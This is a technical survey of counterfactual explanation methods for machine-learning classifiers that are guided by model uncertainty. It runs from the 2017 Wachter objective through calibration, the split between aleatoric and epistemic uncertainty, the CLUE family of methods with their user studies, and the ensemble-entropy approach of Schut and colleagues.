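# Counterfactual explanations found by minimising a model's uncertainty

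## Background: counterfactual explanations and the two kinds of uncertainty

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for a machine-learning model to give a different answer. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000. The explanation might be that the model would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) used this example when it proposed explaining automated decisions this way. Many later papers start from its method of computing such explanations.

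The applicant learns something usable without needing to understand the model's internals. But the explanation describes only the model, so it would still be correct if income had no bearing on repayment, because the bank's model could tie approval to income anyway. In this literature, "counterfactual" usually means the changed input, here the application with £45,000 in the income field, and doesn't imply anything about what a pay rise would cause.

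The simplest counterfactual search returns the nearest input that changes the model's answer, and the model is usually close to undecided on that input. Methods introduced since 2020 look instead for changed inputs on which the model is confident. They draw on research into finding counterfactuals and measuring a model's uncertainty.

### The 2017 objective

Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its errors are small. Wachter and colleagues turned this around: they held the weights fixed and adjusted the input. Their objective is

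$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f(x')$ the model's output for the candidate and $y'$ the output the explanation is meant to reach. The squared term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the candidate gets exactly the target output. The term $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the candidate and the original. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily a missed target counts against a longer distance. In practice one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again, until the output is close enough to the target. (Some later papers attach $\lambda$ to the distance instead, so that a large value has the opposite effect.)

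The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0, plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade-point average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. For another student, it gave a grade-point average of −1.6, which is impossible. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so plain squared distance counts even a drastic change in them as small.

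Their remedy was to divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much that feature ordinarily varies in the data, and to add up the results:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

With this distance, the first student's grade-point average stayed at 3.1 and only the exam score changed, to 34.0. Minimising a sum of absolute changes tends to alter only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to put into a sentence.

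### Why the nearest counterfactual is a borderline case

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another. With two classes, it lies where each has a probability of 0.5. A search for the nearest counterfactual ends at this boundary, as can be seen with a linear model that computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ and turns it into a probability of approval, with a score of 0 corresponding to 0.5. The shortest step that raises the score by $m$ is $(m/\lVert w\rVert^2)\,w$, a closed form that *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) uses in its analysis. The length of this step is $m/\lVert w\rVert$, so raising the score beyond 0 would make the step longer than it needs to be.

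If $w=(3,4)$, which has length 5, an applicant with a score of −2 has an approval probability of 0.12 and is 0.4 units from the boundary. An approval probability of 0.9 requires a score of about 2.2, and the nearest such point is 0.84 units away, more than twice as far. In a search that penalises distance and requires only a change of class, going further past the boundary increases the penalty with no benefit.

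The 2017 objective allows a target of 0.95, but in their second experiment, on diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues asked what would give each person a risk score of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they printed score 0.51. There is also a principled reason to stop soon after crossing the decision boundary. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, defines a counterfactual as the shortest step that crosses the boundary, because a longer step can include changes that did not help to cross it. If the loan applicant receives an alternative that also changes gender from female to male, gender will look like a cause of the refusal even when it made no difference to the model. Any method that goes further to gain confidence runs this risk.

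### The likeness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. One well-known case is a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. Making an adversarial example, like finding a counterfactual explanation, means looking for a small change to an input that alters the model's answer. Wachter and colleagues called the smallest such change "a counterfactual by a different name".

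Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that, for locally linear models, the 2017 method and two standard attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, return the same point under suitable settings. They also compared how the 2017 method and DeepFool ranked features by the change each feature received, using a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The average rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings.

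Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that they are formally equivalent and differ only in what their features mean, so that a change in income can explain something to a person but a change in pixel 412 cannot. Freiesleben objects that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A perfect image classifier would therefore have counterfactuals, such as the nearest 9 to a given 3, but no adversarial examples. This seems right as a matter of definition, but it gives little practical help because the search has no access to the true label and so cannot distinguish one from the other.

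Freiesleben also explains why searches for counterfactuals of images mostly find misclassified points. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and those of different classes lie far apart. A point that is close to one image but that the model assigns to another class is therefore likely to lie where the model had no training data and its predictions are unreliable. The risk is smaller when there are only a few meaningful features and the distance measure is well chosen.

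Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, distinguish two faults a counterfactual can have. In their example, the goal is to change an image of a handwritten 9 into a 4. An unrealistic counterfactual does not resemble a normal 4, while an ambiguous one could be read as either digit. They propose detecting both faults from the classifier's own uncertainty.

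### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to a class. Calibration is how closely that probability matches the rate at which predictions are correct. Under the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

The expected calibration error is the usual summary of a model's calibration. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 0.95 confidence and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80. It makes another 40 at 0.65 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The model is overconfident by 0.15 in the higher-confidence bin and by 0.05 in the other, so its expected calibration error is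 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Guo and colleagues found the same fault in the large networks of the time. A 110-layer image classifier had a calibration error of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Temperature scaling, a very simple correction, reduced the error to 1.26%. It divides all the model's scores by a single number, the temperature, fitted on held-out data. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together.

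Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear correction has this property. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't affect a counterfactual search that only requires a different class, but it does affect one that requires a minimum confidence. In the linear loan model above, a temperature of 2 leaves the boundary in place, so the nearest class-changing point is still 0.4 units away. But a probability of 0.9 now requires a raw score of 4.4 instead of 2.2, which moves the nearest point that reaches it from 0.84 to 1.28 units away.

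Mattei and Loureiro describe deep classifiers as often overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found newer image models underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. They also found that recalibration can increase this error on unfamiliar data. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised the error of another recent model, EVA, by 0.034. Since a counterfactual is itself an altered input, good calibration on ordinary test data is limited evidence of good calibration on counterfactuals.

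Calibration is also difficult when experts disagree about the right label. The usual practice is to calibrate against the majority vote. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a toy dataset in which one cluster of points carries one label with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the full distribution of opinion. Scaling had made the model more confident in the majority label, which three in ten annotators would reject for points in that cluster.

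### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

That kind of disagreement is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from classes that overlap in the data and which more examples do not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely used introduction to the distinction. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) illustrates it with a coin. Uncertainty about the next toss is aleatoric, because the toss stays unpredictable however many earlier ones are recorded. Uncertainty about whether the coin is biased is epistemic, and it shrinks as more tosses are recorded.

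The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features are measured and on the type of model. A new feature can separate two classes that used to overlap, which reduces aleatoric uncertainty, but the model then needs more data to fit the extra dimension. Linear classifiers may agree about a region that contains no data, where more flexible classifiers would disagree.

A single classifier gives one set of probabilities and cannot show how much they would vary among equally good models. A common remedy is an ensemble, several models trained on the same task. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, in bits. With two classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1 at an even split. For an ensemble of $z$ models with predictions $h_1(x),\dots,h_z(x)$, the formulas are

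$$\text{total}=H\Big(\tfrac1z\sum_i h_i(x)\Big),\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\tfrac1z\sum_i H\big(h_i(x)\big),\qquad \text{epistemic}=\text{total}-\text{aleatoric}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, also called predictive entropy. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which credits the decomposition to Depeweg and colleagues, explains the aleatoric formula. If we knew which model was right, there would be no epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of that model's prediction would all be aleatoric. Since we don't know, we average this entropy over the candidate models. The rest of the total is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the ensemble members disagree.

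Three ensembles of two members each show how this works:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The top two rows have the same averaged prediction, so a user who saw only the average could not tell them apart. In the top row, each member makes a fairly confident prediction, but the predictions contradict each other. In the middle row, both members give the classes roughly equal probability. A search for a confident counterfactual aims for a result like the bottom row. Neither component of the uncertainty can be negative, so pushing the total close to zero pushes both close to zero.

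*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that the epistemic term, known in information theory as mutual information, measures divergence between predictions rather than ignorance. In the middle row, for example, two models might both predict (0.5, 0.5) because abundant data show an even split, or because neither has learned anything about the region, and the epistemic term is zero either way. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) acknowledges this challenge but describes the decomposition as arguably the most common entropy-based approach. A low epistemic figure is best read as agreement among these particular models, though some methods for finding counterfactuals treat it as a sign that a counterfactual is realistic.

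### Autoencoders and latent space

Another way to keep counterfactuals realistic is to restrict the search to the latent space of an autoencoder, which is the space of codes it can use to represent inputs. One neural network, the encoder, compresses an input into a short numerical code, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the input from the code. The code is too short to hold everything, so the networks learn to keep the regularities that real inputs share, such as the way pen strokes form digits. A search method encodes the original input, changes the code slightly, decodes the result and checks the classifier's prediction. C-CHVAE, a 2020 method that Pawelczyk and colleagues include in their comparison, looks for the smallest change to the code that changes the predicted class.

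The decoded result tends to resemble real data more than an input altered feature by feature does. It can still lie right at the decision boundary, because the search again takes the smallest move that changes the prediction. Searching in latent space also doesn't remove the similarity to adversarial examples. Attackers search latent spaces too, and on the COMPAS neural network, the rank correlation between C-CHVAE's changes and those of one such attack rounded to 1.00.

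### How researchers score a counterfactual

Four measures recur in the experiments. Sokol and colleagues treat the first three as the fundamental ones.

A counterfactual is *valid* if the model assigns it to the target class. Over a test set, validity is the share of searches that find a valid counterfactual. A counterfactual with a target-class probability of 0.51 counts as just as valid as one with 0.99.

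*Closeness*, which many papers call similarity or proximity, is the distance between the counterfactual and the original input, with lower values better. A closeness value is meaningless unless the distance function is stated. For example, in plain Euclidean distance, the first law student's counterfactual with the implausible collapse in grades is 1.7 units from the original, while the one with the lower exam score is 5.0 units away. The weighted distance was designed to avoid ranking the implausible counterfactual as closer.

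*Sparsity* is the proportion of the $n$ features that changed, $\frac1n\sum_i \mathbb{1}[x_i\neq x'_i]$. Lower is again better. One of the student's two counterfactuals changes two of the three features and scores 2/3, while the other changes one and scores 1/3.

*Plausibility* is how well the counterfactual resembles real data of the target class, and researchers have not settled on one way to measure it. Some measure the distance to the nearest real examples of that class. Others train an autoencoder on the class and measure its error in reconstructing the counterfactual, which they expect to be higher for inputs unlike the training data. The choice of measure can bias a comparison between methods, because a method that searches an autoencoder's latent space has an advantage when another autoencoder is used to score plausibility.

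## 2020 to 2023: counterfactuals that explain why a model is unsure

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE). The method starts from an input on which the model is uncertain and searches for a similar, realistic input on which it is less uncertain, whether or not its answer changes. The features that differ between the two inputs explain the uncertainty. Most other counterfactual searches look for an input that changes the model's answer.

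Antorán and colleagues argue against explaining uncertain predictions directly, because these may well be wrong and may depend more on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, than on any pattern in the data. They would instead explain the uncertainty and keep ordinary explanations for confident predictions. A data scientist might learn from such an explanation that the training data contain too few young borrowers, and a doctor might learn which of a patient's readings are unusual compared with the training data.

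### The Bayesian network behind the uncertainty

CLUE works with any measure of uncertainty that changes smoothly with the input. Antorán and colleagues mostly took theirs from a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has one set of weights, while a Bayesian one has a probability distribution over possible sets, $p(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$. Weights $w$ that fit the training data $D$ well get more probability, and the prior $p(w)$ expresses what seemed likely before any data came in. The network's prediction is an average over this distribution:

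$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

This integral has no exact solution for a neural network, so Antorán and colleagues sampled sets of weights, storing 300 for handwritten digits and 100 for each tabular dataset. In practice, these sets behave like a large ensemble, and the entropy of their combined prediction splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts in the same way. When the model predicts a number instead of a class, the standard deviation of the prediction replaces the entropy.

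### The objective and the search

CLUE searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a common type whose encoder gives a range of likely codes for each input; the search starts from the average code. If $g(z)$ is the input that the decoder builds from code $z$, and $x$ is the original input, CLUE minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\mathcal{H}\big(y\mid g(z)\big)+\lambda_x\,\lVert g(z)-x\rVert_1$$

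The first term is the model's uncertainty about the decoded input. The second is the sum of absolute changes to the features, and $\lambda_x$ sets its weight. Antorán and colleagues chose $\lambda_x$ separately for each dataset so that the two terms had similar sizes. The search runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns the original input into a starting code.
2. The decoder builds an input from the code, and the Bayesian network makes a prediction for it.
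3. The program computes $\mathcal{L}$ and traces its gradient back through the network and the decoder to the code.
4. An optimiser moves the code a little way in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}$.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat at most 35 times, or until progress stalls. The decoder then turns the final code into the counterfactual.

Unlike the 2017 objective, CLUE's has no target output, so the search can end in any class. Suppose a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, an entropy of 0.99 bits. Moving to 0.95 and 0.05 lowers the entropy to 0.29 bits, and so does moving to 0.05 and 0.95. With two classes, a gradient search will tend to strengthen the answer the model already favours, because reaching the other class means passing through an even split, where entropy is highest. With ten digits, there are more ways to lower the entropy. When Antorán and colleagues added a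 little random noise to the starting code and repeated the search, the same ambiguous image turned into different digits.

An example from COMPAS shows the same variety. The model was unsure about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. One search made it more certain by removing the prior conviction and reducing the charge to a misdemeanour, and another by changing her to a man aged 25 to 45. Nobody could act on the second answer, but it shows that the model's certainty can change with sex and age.

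A decoder never rebuilds an input perfectly, so some differences between the original and the counterfactual are noise. For tabular data, Antorán and colleagues therefore highlighted a change in a continuous feature only if it was at least 15 percentile points. For images, they squared the pixel differences and kept the sign, which makes small differences less visible.

### Checking that the uncertainty really fell

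A search can also lower a network's uncertainty by exploiting its weaknesses, much as an adversarial example does. To detect this, Antorán and colleagues trained a separate generative model on real data and treated it as the true source of the data. They sampled artificial examples from it, trained a new Bayesian network and autoencoder on them, and generated counterfactuals for uncertain cases. Because the generative model gives the true label probabilities for any input, they could check whether the counterfactual's label was really less uncertain than the original's.

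The paper that introduced CLUE compared it with two other methods on five datasets: law students' grades, wine quality, credit default, COMPAS and the MNIST handwritten digits. Local sensitivity takes one step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest. U-FIDO selects features to replace and fills them in with values a generative model predicts from the rest. A combined score, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), measured how well each method removed true uncertainty while staying close to the original.

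CLUE did best where inputs were complex. For aleatoric uncertainty on MNIST it scored 0.27, against 0.50 for U-FIDO and 0.68 for local sensitivity (lower is better). On the law-school data, which has only four features, U-FIDO scored 0.51 and CLUE 0.64. U-FIDO can leave features unchanged, which helps when there are few of them. When the score used plausibility under the generative model instead of closeness, CLUE's printed results were the best in six of ten comparisons and tied in a seventh (the paper's text gives eight).

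A test on real MNIST digits shows why a fall in entropy isn't enough. Local sensitivity reduced the network's entropy by 0.60, almost as much as CLUE did (0.63). But the images local sensitivity produced were on average 6.9 units from the nearest training image, compared with 4.4 for CLUE, and the one that Antorán and colleagues printed looks like a digit covered in noise.

### Can people use these explanations?

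In the main user study, each question showed an input on which the model was uncertain, a similar input on which it was certain, and a new input. Participants had to say whether the model would be certain about the new input. Four groups of ten machine-learning graduate students answered 18 questions each, half about law students and half about COMPAS defendants. The groups differed only in where the second input came from.

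| Source of the certain example | All questions | New input certain | New input uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

CLUE's entire lead over the random examples came from the questions where the model was certain. Participants in every group did well on the questions where it was uncertain, probably because a pilot participant had matched each new input with a similar uncertain example. The percentages imply that the model was certain on ten questions and uncertain on eight, so answering "certain" every time would have scored 56%. Participants shown random examples scored barely higher. The differences between CLUE and the other groups had p-values below 0.0001, though Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that their design may violate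 the significance test's assumption of independent observations.

An earlier study, which Antorán and colleagues presented at a 2020 workshop, had found a much smaller benefit. Participants had to draw conclusions from four to six examples at once. Graduate students answered 67% of questions correctly with CLUE and 61% without it, while crowd workers answered 59% correctly with it and 54% without. Each group had ten people or fewer. The larger effect appeared only after a redesign that made the task easier to follow.

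A small study with images had a clearer set-up, because the reason for the network's uncertainty was known. Antorán and colleagues removed 520 sevens from the MNIST training data, choosing those with a dash through the stem and their near neighbours, and did the same for fours with a closed top. The network was then unsure about such digits. Five students who saw only labelled examples predicted its uncertainty correctly 67% of the time, while five who also saw counterfactuals did so 88% of the time.

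### From one answer to a set

CLUE has no firm limit on how far the search may travel, and a single answer can hide other reasons for the uncertainty. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, addressed both problems. They allowed only codes within a distance $\delta$ of the original's code $z_0$, a region known as a δ-ball, and ran many searches from random points inside it. If a step leaves the ball, the method pulls the code back to the surface:

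$$z \leftarrow z_0+\delta\,\frac{z-z_0}{\lVert z-z_0\rVert_2}$$

For example, if $z_0=(0,0)$ and $\delta=2$, a step to $(3,4)$, five units away, is shortened to end at $(1.2,1.6)$. At the end, the method keeps every result whose uncertainty is below a threshold.

Ley and colleagues ran 100 searches for each of the eight MNIST test digits on which their network was most uncertain. Larger balls gave counterfactuals that were less uncertain but further from the original. Adding a small distance penalty brought them much closer but made them slightly more uncertain. Small balls usually contained only one class, and larger ones contained several.

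Searching without a target class is then useful because the set of counterfactuals shows which classes the model confuses. An unclear 7 might have both a confident 7 and a confident 9 nearby. For another digit, the searches found a low-uncertainty 2, 4 and 9, and the 2 was closest to the original.

Many of the 100 answers were near-duplicates, however. In a longer paper, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, searched for $k$ counterfactuals together and rewarded the set for its diversity $D$:

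$$\mathcal{L}(z_1,\dots,z_k)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\mathcal{L}(z_i)-\lambda_D\,D(z_1,\dots,z_k)$$

They proposed six measures of diversity. Three measure the counterfactuals: the average distance between pairs, how far the set moves each feature up and down, and a determinant that falls to zero if two members are identical. The other three measure the model's predictions for them: how many classes the set reaches, how evenly it spreads over them, and how confidently the model assigns the set's best member to each class. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, the determinant equals $1-1/(1+d)^2$. This is 0 for identical points, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so separating near-duplicates raises the determinant far more than spreading out a set that is already diverse.

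In tests on MNIST and credit data with ten counterfactuals at a time, rewarding the determinant also improved almost every other measure and raised average uncertainty only slightly. Measures that count classes are of little use for a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, where diversity has to come from different ways of reaching the same answer.

### One mapping for a whole group

Each CLUE search evaluates the Bayesian network many times to explain one input. The same paper proposed a faster method, GLAM-CLUE (for "global amortised"), which learns a single shift $\theta$ in latent space for a whole group of inputs, such as all uncertain 4s. To explain a new member of the group, it encodes the input, adds $\theta$ and decodes the result. Training minimises

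$$\lambda_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\;\min_{x_c\in X_c}\big\lVert g(z+\theta)-x_c\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $Z$ holds the codes of the uncertain inputs and $X_c$ the confident examples. The sum is small if each shifted input lands near some confident example, and the first term keeps the shift short.

CLUE took 4.68 seconds of processor time to explain one uncertain digit 4, and GLAM-CLUE took 0.0238 seconds, about 200 times less. On credit data the ratio was 186. Training GLAM-CLUE's mapping took 17.6 seconds on average, so it saves time from the fourth input onwards. This excludes the time needed to compute CLUE's own counterfactuals, and the mapping worked best when Ley and colleagues used those as the confident examples. Most of the time went on evaluating the Bayesian network, so the speed-up may differ for other models.

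The fast counterfactuals were about as good as CLUE's on uncertainty and distance combined. Simpler shortcuts, such as moving to the nearest confident training example, also reached low uncertainty but changed the input much more. The model classified 98% of GLAM-CLUE's results for uncertain 4s as 4s, against 87% for CLUE. This difference is expected because GLAM-CLUE targets confident 4s, rather than confident examples of any digit as CLUE does.

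A single shift also summarises how the uncertain members of a group differ from the confident ones, which is hard to see in hundreds of individual explanations. It fails when the uncertain inputs lie in several clusters that need to move in different directions. The user also has to know which group a new input belongs to, or try several mappings and keep the best result. Ley and colleagues did not test any of these extensions in a user study.

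### Explaining a confidence score to the public

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, tested a simpler kind of explanation on a larger and less specialised group. Their question was why a model has, say, 70% confidence in a prediction and not 40% or less. They used logistic regression and defined the confidence score as the gap between the two class probabilities, $U(x)=|2P(x)-1|$, so a probability of 0.85 gives a score of 70%. Given a threshold $T$ for the score, their method solves

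$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\lVert x-x'\rVert_{1,w}+|U(x')-T|$$

with the MAD-weighted distance from 2017. Two constraints apply: the new score must lie on the requested side of $T$, and the predicted class must stay the same. There is no autoencoder. In one example, the model predicted that a service worker earned less than $50,000, with a score of 57.8%. Changing the occupation to manager kept the prediction but lowered the score to 30.1%.

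Le and colleagues recruited 180 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half worked with the income model and half with a model that predicted whether employees would leave their company. In each half, 30 people received no explanation, 30 received tables of counterfactual examples, and 30 received graphs of how the score changed with one feature. Everyone answered ten questions about which of three people would get the model's most confident prediction. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero.

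Both kinds of explanation improved performance on both models. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, an earlier account of the same experiments, reported the effect sizes as rank correlations, where 0 means no difference from the group without explanations:

| Outcome | Income, table | Income, graph | Employees, table | Employees, graph |
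|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

All eight effects were statistically significant. (The 2023 paper describes them all as larger than 0.41, which doesn't fit two of the trust figures.) Graphs and tables did not differ significantly in how much they helped understanding. For the income model, people were more satisfied with graphs than with tables and trusted the model more when shown graphs, but neither difference was significant for the employee model.

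The effect on understanding comes partly from how the groups were compared. People in the group without explanations saw the inputs and the predicted class but no confidence scores. The other participants saw scores for several values of the feature that the question varied, and could often read the ranking directly from them. For about 90% or more of the correct answers on categorical features, participants' written justifications relied on the examples without mentioning any wider pattern.

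The written answers also show how people misread such explanations. The employee data coded categories such as job level as numbers, and many people assumed that a higher number meant a higher score. This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 errors on categorical features in the table group and 21 of the 27 in the graph group. Some people using tables chose whichever employee most resembled the printed example, even when the score followed a simple trend. Some people using graphs declined to extend the line beyond its ends.

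The explanations raised people's trust in the model, but its accuracy had not changed, so the added trust isn't necessarily a good result. The experiments did not measure whether people relied on the model more when it was right, and Le and colleagues left the effect on actual decisions to future work.

### Unchanged answers and weak decoders

CLUE may return a counterfactual that makes the model more confident in the same prediction, which is of little use to someone who has been refused a loan and wants one. On COMPAS, none of its counterfactuals changed the predicted class. Antorán and colleagues explain that the class depends on only two features, age and prior convictions, and that CLUE altered the others, although their example of the woman over 45 does change those two. An optional term in the objective penalises changes in the prediction, which makes a new class even less likely,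 and the constraints of Le and colleagues rule one out.

Tests that use CLUE as a baseline and score it on validity therefore measure something it wasn't designed to achieve. Later methods again search for a counterfactual with a target prediction. In *CONFEX*, Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) treat regions of high uncertainty as ones the counterfactual should avoid. In *AVCG*, Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026) look for a chosen prediction that holds across many plausible models.

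A separate problem is that CLUE's search uses only the decoder's outputs, not the original input. Suppose an odd stroke makes the classifier unsure about a digit, and the autoencoder is too limited to reproduce it. The first reconstruction already lacks the stroke, so much of the uncertainty disappears before the search begins. The explanation then highlights whatever the autoencoder failed to copy, whether or not the classifier responds to it. This is one case of a general objection to explainers that rely on a generative model.

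Antorán and colleagues observed this on MNIST, where passing uncertain digits through a small autoencoder significantly reduced the classifier's entropy without any search. The resulting counterfactuals contained unnecessary changes. Larger autoencoders preserved more of the uncertainty and led to smaller changes, and on COMPAS a code of five or more numbers was enough. The usual scores may not reveal this fault and can even improve because of it. When Ley and colleagues shortened the code, the counterfactuals became blurrier but also less uncertain and more diverse. A more direct check is to compare the classifier's uncertainty on the original input with its uncertainty on the plain reconstruction.

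## 2021: lowering an ensemble's entropy without a generative model

Schut and colleagues removed the autoencoder from the search and returned to looking for a counterfactual in a chosen target class. They objected that generative models take effort to build and maintain, suit some datasets badly, and introduce faults such as blurriness into the counterfactuals. Their method changes the original input directly and relies on the classifier's own uncertainty. This only works if the classifier estimates its uncertainty well, so they used an ensemble of neural networks.

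### Two kinds of uncertainty for two faults

Schut and colleagues began with the 2017 objective but replaced the distance term with $h(x')$, a measure of how hard the counterfactual is to interpret:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\;\lambda\,\ell(f,x',y')+h(x')$$

The loss $\ell$ falls as the classifier $f$ assigns more probability to the target class $y'$, and $h$ is meant to be low for counterfactuals that are both realistic and unambiguous.

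They called a counterfactual realistic if it is likely among real examples of the target class, which means that $p(x'\mid y')$ is high. Bayes' rule splits this quantity into two factors:

$$p(x'\mid y')=\frac{p(y'\mid x')\,p(x')}{p(y')}\;\propto\;p(y'\mid x')\,p(x')$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is best. A classifier estimates $p(y'\mid x')$, the probability of the target class given the input. The factor $p(x')$ is how common such inputs are in the data, whatever their class.

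Suppose the target is a house likely to sell for $300,000. One candidate has six bathrooms and one bedroom, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.95. Another gets 0.90, but houses like it are 20 times as common. Multiplying each probability by how common such houses are, relative to the first candidate, gives 0.95 and 18, so the second candidate is about 19 times as likely among houses of the target class.

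An ordinary classifier does not estimate $p(x')$. Schut and colleagues used low epistemic uncertainty instead, because models trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions near that data and different ones away from it. They used aleatoric uncertainty to detect ambiguity.

An earlier experiment supports this pairing. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Blending the digits' codes in an autoencoder's latent space gave ambiguous images that still looked like handwriting. Their total entropy rose, while epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant. Blending the pixels gave images of two overlaid digits, unlike anything in the training data, and epistemic uncertainty rose sharply.

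The substitution is still less exact than the equation suggests, because epistemic uncertainty isn't a probability. It can at best rank candidates by how common they are, and the ranking can be wrong. Smith and Gal also found "holes" in latent space, where their network confidently classified meaningless images as digits. They estimated its uncertainty with dropout, which obtains many predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. Combining several networks trained from different starting weights removed some of the holes. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it has perfect epistemic uncertainty and captures all the invariances in the data, but real ensembles only approximate such a network.

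### Why the objective reduces to one term

Schut and colleagues set $h$ to the ensemble's predictive entropy, which is low only when both kinds of uncertainty are low. They then showed that $h$ is unnecessary if $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $-\ln \bar p(y'\mid x')$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the members' probabilities. Their Proposition 1 states that an input that minimises the cross-entropy to the target class also minimises the predictive entropy.

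The proof is short. Cross-entropy cannot go below 0, and it equals 0 only when the target class has probability 1. Every other class then has probability 0, so the predictive entropy is 0 as well, which is the lowest value it can take. The objective becomes

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\ell(f,x',y')$$

with no $\lambda$ to tune and no second term to balance against the first.

The proposition concerns only the exact minimum, which a real search never reaches. Neural classifiers normally use a softmax function, which gives every class a probability above 0, as the proof assumes. The best attainable cross-entropy is therefore above 0, and the input that attains it need not have the lowest entropy. For example, if the target is the first of three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have a lower cross-entropy than 0.89, 0.11 and 0, but a higher entropy (0.39 against 0.35 nats, the unit for natural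 logarithms).

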